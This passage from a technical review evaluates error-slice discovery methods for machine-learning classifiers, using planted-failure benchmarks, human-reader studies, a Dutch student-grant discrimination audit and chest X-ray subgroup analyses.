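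Several confirmed groups can also reflect a single weakness. In the code-lookup audit, JANUS confirmed six properties, the strongest of which was a long chain of lookups. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code and 7.5% on those that needed one. Four of the other five properties were combinations that included a long chain, so counting these as separate failures from the long chain itself would exaggerate how much the audit found.

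The flagging guarantees limit false flags but do not ensure that every group on which the classifier performs worse is flagged. For example, a procedure that never flags anything has a false flagging rate of zero. Simultaneous bounds cover every group in their family, but the classifier can perform worse on a group outside the family than any of the bounds indicates.

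## Controlled experiments: planted failures and human readers

A significance test can confirm a performance gap only in the slices that a detector returns, so it cannot reveal failing groups that the detector missed. To measure those misses, researchers need a classifier with known failures, which they usually create by planting the failures themselves.

### Why a false discovery rate needs a complete list of failures

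Suppose a detector returns ten slices for a photo classifier, and the auditors know of two groups on which the classifier fails. Three of the slices match those groups. The other seven may be meaningless, or they may be real failures that nobody has identified yet, so the false discovery rate could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. The auditors know that the detector found both known groups, but not what share of all failing groups those two make up.

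Inspecting the seven slices doesn't establish whether they are real failures. Low accuracy in a slice is weak evidence, because the detector picked the slice's members partly for being errors. Plumb and colleagues also point out that nobody can list every meaningful subset of a photo collection and check which ones fail. The shuffling test by Repantis and colleagues avoids this problem, but it measures false alarms when there are no real failures to find, not the share of reports that are false when real failures are present.

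SpotCheck, the test framework built by Plumb and colleagues, uses synthetic images simple enough for researchers to list nearly all of the classifier's failures. Each image has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text, which vary in size, colour and texture. The classifier predicts whether a square is present. To plant a failure, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as a square with a circle, and mislabel every training image that has it. The test images keep their correct labels.

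They then check that the classifier learned what they intended. Its accuracy was about 99% on images outside the planted groups and close to zero inside them. Any other group on which it was right only half the time could therefore contain at most about 2% of the images outside the planted groups.

### Discovery rates on synthetic images

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each with one to three planted groups, and each group was defined by five to seven features. They tested Spotlight, Domino, their own PlaneSpot, and Barlow, an older detector that fits a decision tree to embeddings. Each detector received the test images that contained squares and could return up to ten slices. A slice matched a group if at least 80% of the slice's images belonged to the group. A group counted as found if its matching slices together contained at least 80% of the group's images.

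| Detector | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs (looser rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The table's false discovery rates could greatly understate how many false leads someone would find by reading all ten slices, although the reader could rule some out because the classifier is highly accurate on them. The calculation counts only as many slices from the top of the list as are needed to reach the discovery rate. If the first slice captures the only planted group, the false discovery rate is 0%, even if the other nine match nothing. The calculation also leaves out every configuration in which the detector found no group.

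When a classifier failed on more groups, all four detectors found a smaller share of those groups, and a larger share of the slices they returned were false. Earlier benchmarks, including the one published with Domino, planted only one failure in each classifier, so they probably overstated how well detectors work.

Narrow groups were also harder for every detector except Spotlight to find. Each feature added to a group's definition makes the group rarer. If every feature had two equally common values, a group defined by five features would contain 1 image in 32, and a group defined by seven would contain 1 in 128.

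Plumb and colleagues trace a significant portion of the misses to slices that merged several planted groups. Suppose a detector returns two groups of 100 images each as a single slice. Each group makes up only half the slice, so under the 80% rule the detector has missed both. The slice is still more useful to an investigator than that score implies, since the classifier gets nearly all 200 images wrong and a careful reader might notice two kinds of image. But anyone looking for a single description could easily settle on one that fits neither group.

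The rates in the table also assume settings that the researchers had tuned on known planted groups, which an auditor doesn't have.

### The same test on photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. In one setup, the classifier had to detect animals, and the researchers planted failures by mislabelling the training photographs of zebras and those of elephants with people. In 25 of 90 setups, the classifier did not learn every planted failure, so the discovery rates come from the other 65. They report no false discovery rate, because a classifier trained on real photographs also has failures that nobody planted.

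The researchers lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, so the merged slice of 200 images would count as finding both groups. Discovery rates still fell sharply, and the best detector missed about half of the planted groups. Photographs vary far more than drawings of squares and circles, the unplanted failures may have interfered, and the settings were probably not the best for each setup. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the synthetic rates as estimates for realistic data.

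The trends were more reliable than the exact numbers. Narrow groups were harder to plant in classifiers that already had several groups, and their share of successfully planted groups fell from 54% with one group to 40% with three. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran extra setups in which they varied only the number of groups or only their narrowness. Detectors again generally did worse with several groups, and all of them did worse with narrow ones.

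The ranking was less stable. Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP embeddings, which suit photographs better than drawings. Domino also beat PlaneSpot when there was a single broad group, but PlaneSpot did better with several. To choose between these two, an auditor would need to know how many failures the classifier has.

### Newer comparisons

The SpotCheck results date from 2023, and the detectors it tested from 2021 and 2022. More recent comparisons have not produced a stable ranking either. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran three of the same detectors on Domino's benchmark and measured precision-at-10. PlaneSpot came last for all three kinds of planted failure:

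| Detector | Spurious correlation | Rare group | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

Yu and colleagues propose MCSD, a detector that links each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then selects a limited share of the data with high losses and many links between the selected examples. Differences between this benchmark and SpotCheck could explain PlaneSpot's fall from first place to last. This benchmark has one failure per classifier, a setting in which PlaneSpot had no advantage over Domino on photographs. It also scores the top ten examples, whereas SpotCheck scores how much of a group the slices cover.

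In 2026, Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets: Waterbirds; MetaShift, which pairs cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones; CelebA, with sex as the label; and pairs of handwritten digits whose sum the classifier had to predict. The table gives precision-at-10, followed by the precision of the whole slice. All the results are for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages.

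| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
| K-means | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |

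On Waterbirds, seven of Domino's ten top examples belonged to the right group, but only about one in six members of the whole slice did. With an ordinary network in place of the concept bottleneck model, the figures were 53% and 5%. This gap matters because if debiasing used the whole slice as a group label, most of the examples with that label would not belong to the group.

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. First, it clusters only misclassified examples, and Konforti and colleagues suggest that this explains much of its lead. If conflicting images make up 60% of a classifier's errors, a random sample of those errors will be about 60% conflicting. Running k-means on the errors alone would have shown how much the rest of the method adds. Second, CB-SLICE works from concept labels, and in all four datasets the concepts included the traits that define the hidden groups, such as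 the background in Waterbirds. The comparison therefore shows that CB-SLICE can pick out the relevant trait from a list that contains it, which is easier than finding a trait that nobody recorded.

Neither metric measures recall. A slice of ten images, all from a true group of 500, would score 100% on both. Konforti and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that small, uniform slices can isolate distinct failures within a broad group. They treat slices that match no known group as previously unknown failures and examine some of them by eye, but they don't report a false discovery rate.

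Scores for the same detector can differ widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues list Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds as 100%, whereas Konforti and colleagues measured 53% to 72%. The choice of validation images may explain part of the gap. Bird type and background are not correlated in the official validation set, so images that break the training set's usual pairing are common there. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where such images make up about 5%, which is closer to what an auditor looking for a rare group would face.

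In all of these comparisons, the researchers' own detector had the best overall results. Those results may still be correct, but this is a reason to give more weight to a detector's scores in other people's tests.

### Artefacts planted in chest X-rays

Planting a failure in medical images is closer to practice. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artefacts to real chest X-rays: a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and bright vertical lines. Each artefact appeared in a share *p* of the images with an enlarged heart and in a share 1 − *p* of the others. At *p* = 0.8, both artefacts appeared in 64% of the images with an enlarged heart and 4% of the others. At *p* = 0.6, both appeared in 36% and 16%. In the test images, the artefacts were unrelated to whether the heart was enlarged.

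The researchers treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. An audit by the recorded attribute showed a gap that widened as *p* rose, but it missed the much larger gaps that the tag caused. A simplified version of Domino, which used neither the artefact labels nor the true diagnoses, divided the images into 15 slices. The slices with the least mixing of artefacts had accuracies close to those of the planted groups. In their 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the test at *p* = 0.8 and found separate slices for all four combinations (no artefact, lines, tag, both), with only mild mixing.

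This is good evidence that the method can find a strong hidden artefact, but it does not show how often the method would do so in practice. The 2025 study set γ, the weight on the classifier's predictions, just before the point where the slices became much less pure, and measuring purity required the artefact labels. The purity score also uses only the purest slice for each attribute, so the other slices can be mixed without lowering the score.

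One slice in the 2025 study matched none of the planted groups in its accuracy or its mix of artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues attribute it to some other factor in the underlying X-rays, but it could also be a false discovery. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the list of true failures is complete only for the artefacts.

### How planted failures may differ from natural ones

Planted failures tend to be extreme. In SpotCheck, the classifier is wrong about almost every member of a planted group and right about almost everything else, so errors and low confidence clearly mark the group. Errors would mark a natural group with 80% accuracy, compared with 90% elsewhere, much less clearly, because the classifier is still right about most of its members. The 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues describes its artefacts as "highly impactful features by design".

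A planted group may also be easier to see in the classifier's embedding. A classifier has to detect the circle to get squares with circles wrong and other squares right. A natural failure can instead happen because the classifier barely detects a trait it should use.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that searching for fine differences between images by clustering embeddings is paradoxical, because training can discard those differences. Subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images could lower accuracy but leave only a faint trace in the embeddings.

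Even in standard benchmarks, the group on which a classifier fails may not exactly match the official group. Konforti and colleagues found that their classifier correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water. In one slice of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, CB-SLICE traced the errors mainly to the classifier wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that annotation are waterbirds. A detector that isolated the landbirds misclassified because of their predicted size would have low recall for the official group, but it would be more useful to an investigator looking for the cause.

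Plumb and colleagues do not settle whether planted failures differ from natural ones in ways that affect detectors. An evaluation can avoid this problem by using natural failures and testing each finding separately, which doesn't require a complete list of the classifier's failures.

### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this with human readers. They trained a model on COCO without planting any failures and looked at five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

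The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience in machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. They looked at each slice's top 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and described a group on which the model did worse. They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the description was to write.

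This produced 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to find images that resembled the description and checked by hand which ones matched, up to 40. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object. They excluded the 44 hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

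| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped people find real failures, but about one in four of the hypotheses it led to were wrong. With PlaneSpot, which had the highest discovery rate in SpotCheck, about half were wrong. People who looked at random errors, the baseline, were right about a third of the time, perhaps because a group with many errors shows up often in any sample of errors.

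The check was imprecise. Suppose the model detects 60% of objects overall and 50% in the group that someone described. With 15 matching images, the measured gap would exceed 20 points almost a quarter of the time, even though the true gap is 10. The study also excluded hypotheses with few matching images, so its results provide little evidence about rare groups. The 136 hypotheses came from only 15 people and 60 slices, so they are not fully independent.

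Readers often disagreed about what a slice showed. Among the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25%, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. A single investigator's description of a slice is therefore not a reliable record of what the detector found. Differing descriptions may still be correct, since a slice can overlap with more than one failing group, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat them as candidates to discuss.

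### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Researchers have often judged detectors by coherence, meaning how easily one description covers most of a slice. The Spotlight paper, for example, criticised a competing method because the examples within its slices seemed to have little in common. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. Of the hypotheses whose description matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two detectors.

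For example, suppose a model detects 85% of trains, both in snow and elsewhere. Among 400 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 60. These 60 look alike, so a detector that rewards similarity and errors may well put 20 of them at the top of a slice. Every reader writes "trains in snow", all 20 images match that description, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%. Yet the model does no worse on trains in snow than on other trains. The slice is coherent because its images share a trait, but the detector has left out the 340 snow photographs in which the model detected the train.

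The remedy is again to measure accuracy on new images that fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that takes a description and tries to find every example that fits. Its developers see it as a complement to detectors, which supply the hypotheses. Several participants in the 2023 study had asked for something similar because they wanted to see how the model did on images beyond the 20 in the slice. Johnson and colleagues also propose showing people counterexamples, since most search tools retrieve more examples that support a hypothesis.

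*HiBug2* (2025) reports a user study in which four machine learning and computer vision practitioners compared HiBug2 with its predecessor on a classifier of bear species. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence of its slices, the attributes they covered, their usefulness and the overall experience. The study did not test whether the slices led to correct conclusions, and given the 2023 results, a preference for coherent slices is poor evidence that they do.

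### Descriptions written by machines

A language model or CLIP can describe the slices so that nobody has to interpret 20 photographs, but the description can be wrong. Konforti and colleagues report that for one slice of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino gave the explanation "man" and another tool, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". A team that relied on either word could collect the wrong data.

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, propose separate measures for two properties that are easy to confuse. The *hardness ratio* is the share of a tool's sentences that describe real failures, meaning that the model's average performance on all images that fit the sentence is below its overall average by more than a chosen margin. The *coverage ratio* is the average share of a cluster's images that a sentence fits. In the example above, "trains in snow" would have perfect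 coverage but fail the hardness test. Csurka and colleagues also measure how many of the sentences that pass the hardness test a tool finds. They can do this because the tool chooses from a fixed list, which they can check in full.

The method is designed to avoid descriptions that are true but irrelevant. It clusters the difficult and easy images separately, pairs each difficult cluster with the most similar easy one, and keeps the sentences that fit the difficult cluster better than the easy one. If a model fails on snowy streets at night but works on snowy streets by day, the comparison should remove "snow" and keep "night".

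Zhang and colleagues tested machine-written descriptions against a benchmark with a complete list of natural failures. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 photographs. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 42 kinds of failure, half of them for object detection, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these definitions. The team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object that matched none of the definitions, so no other errors remained.

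On the object detection part, GH-ESD returned 102 sentences, of which 74% matched a defined failure, and they covered 90% of the defined failures. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched a defined failure, and they covered 71%. The false discovery rates were therefore 26% and 64%, even though a description only had to be relevant to a defined failure to count as a match.

These rates may still underestimate false alarms in ordinary use, because stray errors are a likely source of them and the benchmark has none. Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged relevance and generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured GH-ESD's wording. The benchmark also contains only failures that three people could notice and describe.

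GH-ESD's success seems to come mostly from difficulties that a language model could anticipate without seeing the data. Its precision-at-10 was 73% overall, 62% with only the difficulties that the language model proposed from a description of the task, and 21% with only those drawn from captions of the actual images. A fault that nobody would think to look for, like the blue veil on the satellite images, is a much harder test.

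## Audits of real data: student grants and chest X-rays

Two audits have applied clustering detectors to data without planted failures. One examined a Dutch rule for checking student grants, and the other examined a classifier of chest X-rays. The researchers could compare the clusters with information the detectors did not have. In the first audit this was official statistics on migration background, and in the second it was diagnoses and patient records.

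### The student-grant rule

Dutch students could claim a grant for living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a formula to help decide whose address to check. Holstege and colleagues give it as

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the next levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students generally get more points the younger they are and the closer they live to their parents. The adjustment adds up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on the ages in two sets of records. A score of 60 or more means "high risk".

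For example, a 21-year-old who lives 8 km from their parents gets 55 points. Without an adjustment, an MBO 1-2 student scores 66 and counts as high risk, while a university student scores 44 and does not.

The formula does not use ethnicity or origin, but it still put students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent born outside Europe) at a disadvantage. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

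### What the three clusters contained

Holstege and colleagues applied a bias-aware clustering algorithm to the 214,599 students whom the rule scored in 2014. The algorithm used each student's type of education, age band and distance band, and its score was whether the rule classified the student as high risk. It returned three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
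| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
| Classified as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimated) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In the held-out data, the high-risk rate was 49.5% in cluster 3 and 14.0% outside it. All three clusters differed from the other students at the 0.1% significance level, including cluster 2, whose rate was only 2 percentage points lower. With almost 43,000 students in the test, even a difference too small to matter can be highly statistically significant.

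Large differences are unsurprising, because the detector clustered the students on the same three features that the rule used. Before the adjustment, students with the same combination of features get the same score, and 80 of the 160 combinations in the published table score 60 or more. Almost any division that separates short distances from long ones, or vocational students from university students, will therefore produce clusters with very different high-risk rates. An auditor who had the formula could have predicted this without clustering.

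The detector did not have the formula, so the result shows that it can point towards the features behind a decision. But it recovered the rule only partly. The cluster sizes and rates imply that cluster 2 held about 55% of all high-risk students and cluster 3, the worst cluster, about 41%. An investigator who looked only at cluster 3 would have missed most of the students the rule flagged.

### Decisions without known outcomes

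The audit measured high-risk decisions rather than errors, partly because true outcomes existed only for the 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed by hand. It therefore provides no evidence that the method can find groups with higher misclassification rates, although the OECD catalogue entry *Unsupervised bias scan tool* describes a clustering tool of this kind as doing so.

DUO's checks could not easily fill this gap, because staff had chosen whom to check. In *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Algorithm Audit, the foundation that also publishes the clustering tool, used official origin statistics to follow students through the whole process. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. DUO also found more misuse among them, but it had checked them far more often. Algorithm Audit concluded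 that the data could not show whether misuse was actually more common in this group, and that the available random sample was too small to tell.

A Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop such profiling and instead check either everyone or people chosen at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. It cited discrimination, public trust and cost. Random checks would also help auditors, because they would provide outcomes for a representative sample.

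### Cluster 3 as a substitute group label

Suppose someone used membership of cluster 3 as an inferred group label for "non-European migration background". Holstege and colleagues don't report how accurate this label would be, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

- Cluster 3 contains 41% of 35,042, or about 14,400, students with that background.
- Clusters 1 and 2 contain about 5,600 and 20,900.
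- Precision is therefore 41%, and recall is 14,400 out of 40,900, or about 35%.

Most students with the label would not have a non-European background, and almost two thirds of those who do would not get the label.

The 41% is an estimate because the researchers did not know individual students' origins. Statistics Netherlands supplied the share for each combination of education, age and distance, and the researchers averaged these shares, weighted by the make-up of each cluster. The estimate should be close because students with the same combination are always in the same cluster. The main sources of error are rounding and the suppression of very small groups.

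For comparison, Algorithm Audit reports that 36.0% of the 42,800 students the rule classified as high-risk had a non-European background. Its figures for the other students also make it possible to calculate recall.

| Students who get the label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in cluster 3 | 41% | 35% |
| Everyone the rule classified as high risk | 36% | 37% |
| 35,042 students chosen at random | 19% | 16% |

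Cluster 3 identifies the disadvantaged group about twice as well as chance, but hardly better than the high-risk flag, a decision the auditors already had before clustering. But the clustering also describes the students by education and distance, which gives an investigator something to follow up.

The calculation leaves out 34,050 students to whom the rule gave no risk score, usually because their parents' address was unknown. About 38% of them had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit explains that the parents of refugees and other immigrants are more often missing from the records. If these students count as missed, recall falls to about 26%.

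In 2019, the treatment of such students determined whether there was a gap at all. By then, most of the students with this grant were in vocational education, and the rule gave no score to 11,260 of about 50,230. Around 71% of those 11,260 had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit's counts imply the following high-risk rates:

| Students in 2019 | Non-European background | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
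| Including those without a score | 29% | 30% |
| Only those with a score | 48% | 34% |

Holstege and colleagues repeated the clustering for 2019 on the students with a score and got two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46% and 17%. An estimated 36% of the students in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 14% in the second. The first cluster held about 74% of the students in the held-out data, so it would be a very poor label for non-European background. Its recall would be about 88%, but only because it covers most students. Its precision would be 36%, which is 6 points above the share of students with a non-European background among all those with a score.

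### Changed settings and later decisions

Algorithm Audit had already run the same detector on the 2014 data, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. The worst cluster in that run had 27,196 students, of whom 53% were high risk. All the students in the cluster were in MBO 3-4, although the rule gave MBO 1-2 students the highest education factor and 63% of all grant recipients in MBO 1-2 had a non-European background. The worst cluster in the later run, which used different settings, included both levels. Algorithm Audit describes its clusters as broadly in line with the official statistics, which is fair for the general pattern but not for which students the clusters included.

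The disparity also grew after the rule had classified students, when staff selected whom to check. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 22.0% of grant recipients, 36.0% of the high-risk group and 63.2% of those selected for a check. Within the high-risk group, they were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. Clusters based on the rule's classifications could not reveal the disparity added by staff selection. An auditor could use selection for a check as the score instead, but the same three columns would still limit what the detector could find.

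Holstege and colleagues write that their clustering tool alone cannot establish discrimination, and is only a starting point for experts who assess the results in light of the law. The legal outcome of this case supports their view, because clustering cannot establish whether a risk factor has an objective justification. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found a violation because DUO had no such justification for its risk factors.

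### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues had true outcomes for their chest X-rays, so they could measure errors directly. They trained a classifier on 178,684 images to detect an enlarged heart, formed 15 groups on another 22,263 images, and assigned 22,281 test images to those groups. The groups again came from the simplified version of Domino, which clusters on CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions. For comparison, the researchers also measured performance on 17 groups defined by recorded traits such as sex, age, race and type of image.

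| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 15 | 17 |
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Groups with a significant gap in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant gap in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

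The tests compared each group with all other images, using a Bonferroni correction. Because the researchers formed the groups on separate data, the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity also differed significantly in 10 of the 15 discovered groups.

The comparison favours the discovered groups in one respect, because each recorded group has a single trait, such as "female" or "over 60", whereas a cluster can reflect many traits at once. Combining recorded traits can also reveal larger gaps. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited classifiers that infer gender from photographs of faces. They combined demographic traits with conditions such as lighting and image quality, and found worst-group gaps of up to 26 points. Their method needs a label for every trait, so it is not a detector in the sense used here. But their findings suggest that searching combinations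 of traits in the X-ray records might have revealed larger gaps.

### Groups that the records could not explain

To find out what the images in a group had in common, Bissoto and colleagues compared each recorded trait inside and outside the group. They kept differences that were statistically significant and reasonably large. The strongest associations were with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. Sex was mildly associated with five groups. The only ethnic category significantly associated with any group was "Pacific Islander", with one group.

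The published descriptions of 7 of the 15 groups include the word "unknown". Group A6, in which the classifier detected only 22% of enlarged hearts, showed no strong association with any trait. Two groups of side views, A1 and A13, had similar profiles but accuracies of 0.91 and 0.85. Groups A4 and A14 also had similar profiles but sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15. This difference is less certain because the confidence interval for A4 runs from about 0.21 to 0.57.

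Bissoto and colleagues treat such differences as a reason for experts to look for traits missing from the records. This is sensible, but the experts may find nothing, because a significant difference does not guarantee that the group is meaningful.

The descriptions also changed with the embedding. The researchers repeated the analysis with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text. The range of accuracy was similar, from 0.61 to 0.94, but four groups were now associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. A group of older patients appeared, and the link with body mass index (BMI) disappeared. An investigator using BiomedCLIP would therefore have listed different patients as affected.

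Two of the worst groups did appear with both embeddings. In both runs, one had an accuracy of 0.61 and almost entirely positive predictions, and the other was associated with positive predictions and pacemakers. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because both runs clustered on the same predictions and differed only in the embedding.

### A group of positive predictions

Group A5 had the lowest accuracy in the first run. The classifier's sensitivity on this group was 0.98 and its specificity was 0.02, so it predicted positive for about 98% of the images, whether or not the heart was enlarged. The group's published description lists only one characteristic, positive predictions.

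Clustering on predictions almost automatically produces such a group. The invented figures below describe 1,000 X-rays on which a classifier has the same overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as in the study. The X-rays are grouped by whether the classifier's prediction was positive or negative.

| Images | Number | With an enlarged heart | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
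| Positive prediction | 120 | 70 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Negative prediction | 880 | 80 | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 87% | 47% | 94% |

The groups have accuracies of 58% and 91%, almost the same range as the 15 discovered groups, although nobody looked at any trait of the patients or images. The real detector also used embeddings, so most of its groups contain mixed predictions. But the example shows that a wide range of accuracies is not in itself evidence of hidden groups.

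A5's accuracy is no worse than that of positive predictions in general. When a classifier labels every image in a group positive, its accuracy equals the share of those images that show the disease, which was 61% in A5. Across the whole test set, the published rates imply that about 58% of positive predictions were correct, or between 52% and 64% allowing for rounding. A5 could therefore be little more than a large sample of the classifier's positive predictions.

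Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how common the disease is may partly explain the gaps in accuracy. They argue that these differences cannot fully explain the gaps, because sensitivity and *AUROC* also differ. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. AUROC was 0.67 in A5 and 0.86 overall. This was the only significant AUROC gap in the study.

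However, these measures still depend on selection by prediction, even though they don't depend on how common the disease is. In a group selected for positive predictions, sensitivity has to be high, and AUROC tends to fall because the group excludes the healthy patients who are easy to classify. Most of the healthy patients who remain have high scores, so they are hard to rank below the real cases.

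The study describes the classifier's confidence in A5 as inflated and reports that this persisted after controlling for every recorded trait. The rates alone do not establish inflation, because if each A5 patient's image indicated a 61% chance of an enlarged heart, answering positive for all of them would be the most accurate choice.

A better test would compare A5 with other images that the classifier scored similarly. If the classifier were wrong more often in A5, something other than the prediction would have to explain the difference. The same test would help with A10, the pacemaker group, which Bissoto and colleagues later used for retraining. The classifier's accuracy on A10 was only 0.76, but its AUROC of 0.87 was about average, so it ranked these patients about as well as it ranked others.

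### Referring a group to a specialist

Bissoto and colleagues argue that groups like A5 and A6 are useful even without an explanation. The detector can assign a new patient to a group from the image and the classifier's output alone, before anyone knows the diagnosis. If the classifier has performed badly on that group, the hospital can send the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer can also monitor the group separately, which would help it meet its duty under EU law to keep checking medical devices that are in use.

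The warning would be justified for A5, because the classifier was wrong about 39% of these patients, compared with 13% of all patients, and a doctor should know that whatever the cause. But asking a specialist to confirm every positive prediction would have much the same effect without a detector. Checking only positive predictions would not help patients whose disease the classifier missed.

Bissoto and colleagues' main example of missed disease is A0, a group associated with men and high BMI. The classifier's sensitivity on this group was only 0.10. They suggest referring patients with these characteristics for manual assessment, but this suggestion has two difficulties.

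The low sensitivity in this group may not extend to everyone with the same trait. Among all recorded patients with a BMI above 40, sensitivity was 0.47, the same as the overall figure. That category includes women, so sensitivity could still be lower for heavy men, but nobody has reported it for all heavy men. As with the photographs of trains in snow, the researchers would need to measure performance on everyone who fits the description.

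The other is that low sensitivity does not mean that the classifier missed the disease in many of the group's patients. Enlarged hearts were rare in A0. The published rates imply that about 8% of the patients whom the classifier cleared in A0 had an enlarged heart, compared with about 9% of all cleared patients. A specialist who reviewed the cleared patients in A0 would therefore find no more missed cases per hundred than one who reviewed cleared patients at random. Fairness may still justify referral, since a patient in A0 who has the disease is very unlikely to get a positive result. These estimates are rough because A0 contained only about 35 patients with the disease, judging by the width of the confidence interval.

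### What each design can establish

Neither the grant audit nor the X-ray study could measure a discovery rate. The grant audit could test whether a cluster matched a particular demographic group, because official statistics existed for that group, but it could not measure errors. The X-ray study could, but it had no list of the true hidden groups to compare with its clusters.

The grant clusters correctly pointed to vocational education and short distances, which Algorithm Audit independently identified as causes of the disparity. That is enough to prompt an inquiry. The X-ray groups show that a classifier's reliability varies greatly between images, which can help doctors decide when to trust it. It would not be safe in either case to treat the worst cluster as a list of the members of a disadvantaged group.

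The gaps would be more informative beside a simple baseline. For the grants, the worst cluster was only slightly better as a label for migration background than the group of students whom the rule classified as high risk. In the X-ray audit, A5 was about as accurate as the baseline set of images with a positive prediction. A detector that clusters on a model's inputs or outputs finds something new only to the extent that its groups differ from what those inputs or outputs already show.

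An audit result of no gap is also ambiguous. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods for clinical risk models, lists three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test. For example, the Dutch auditors might have missed the disparity if they had clustered students on features unrelated to the rule.

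## Theory: how wrong group labels change a debiasing method

In the Dutch audit, membership in the worst cluster would have been a poor label for migration background. The harm from such a label depends on how a debiasing method uses it.

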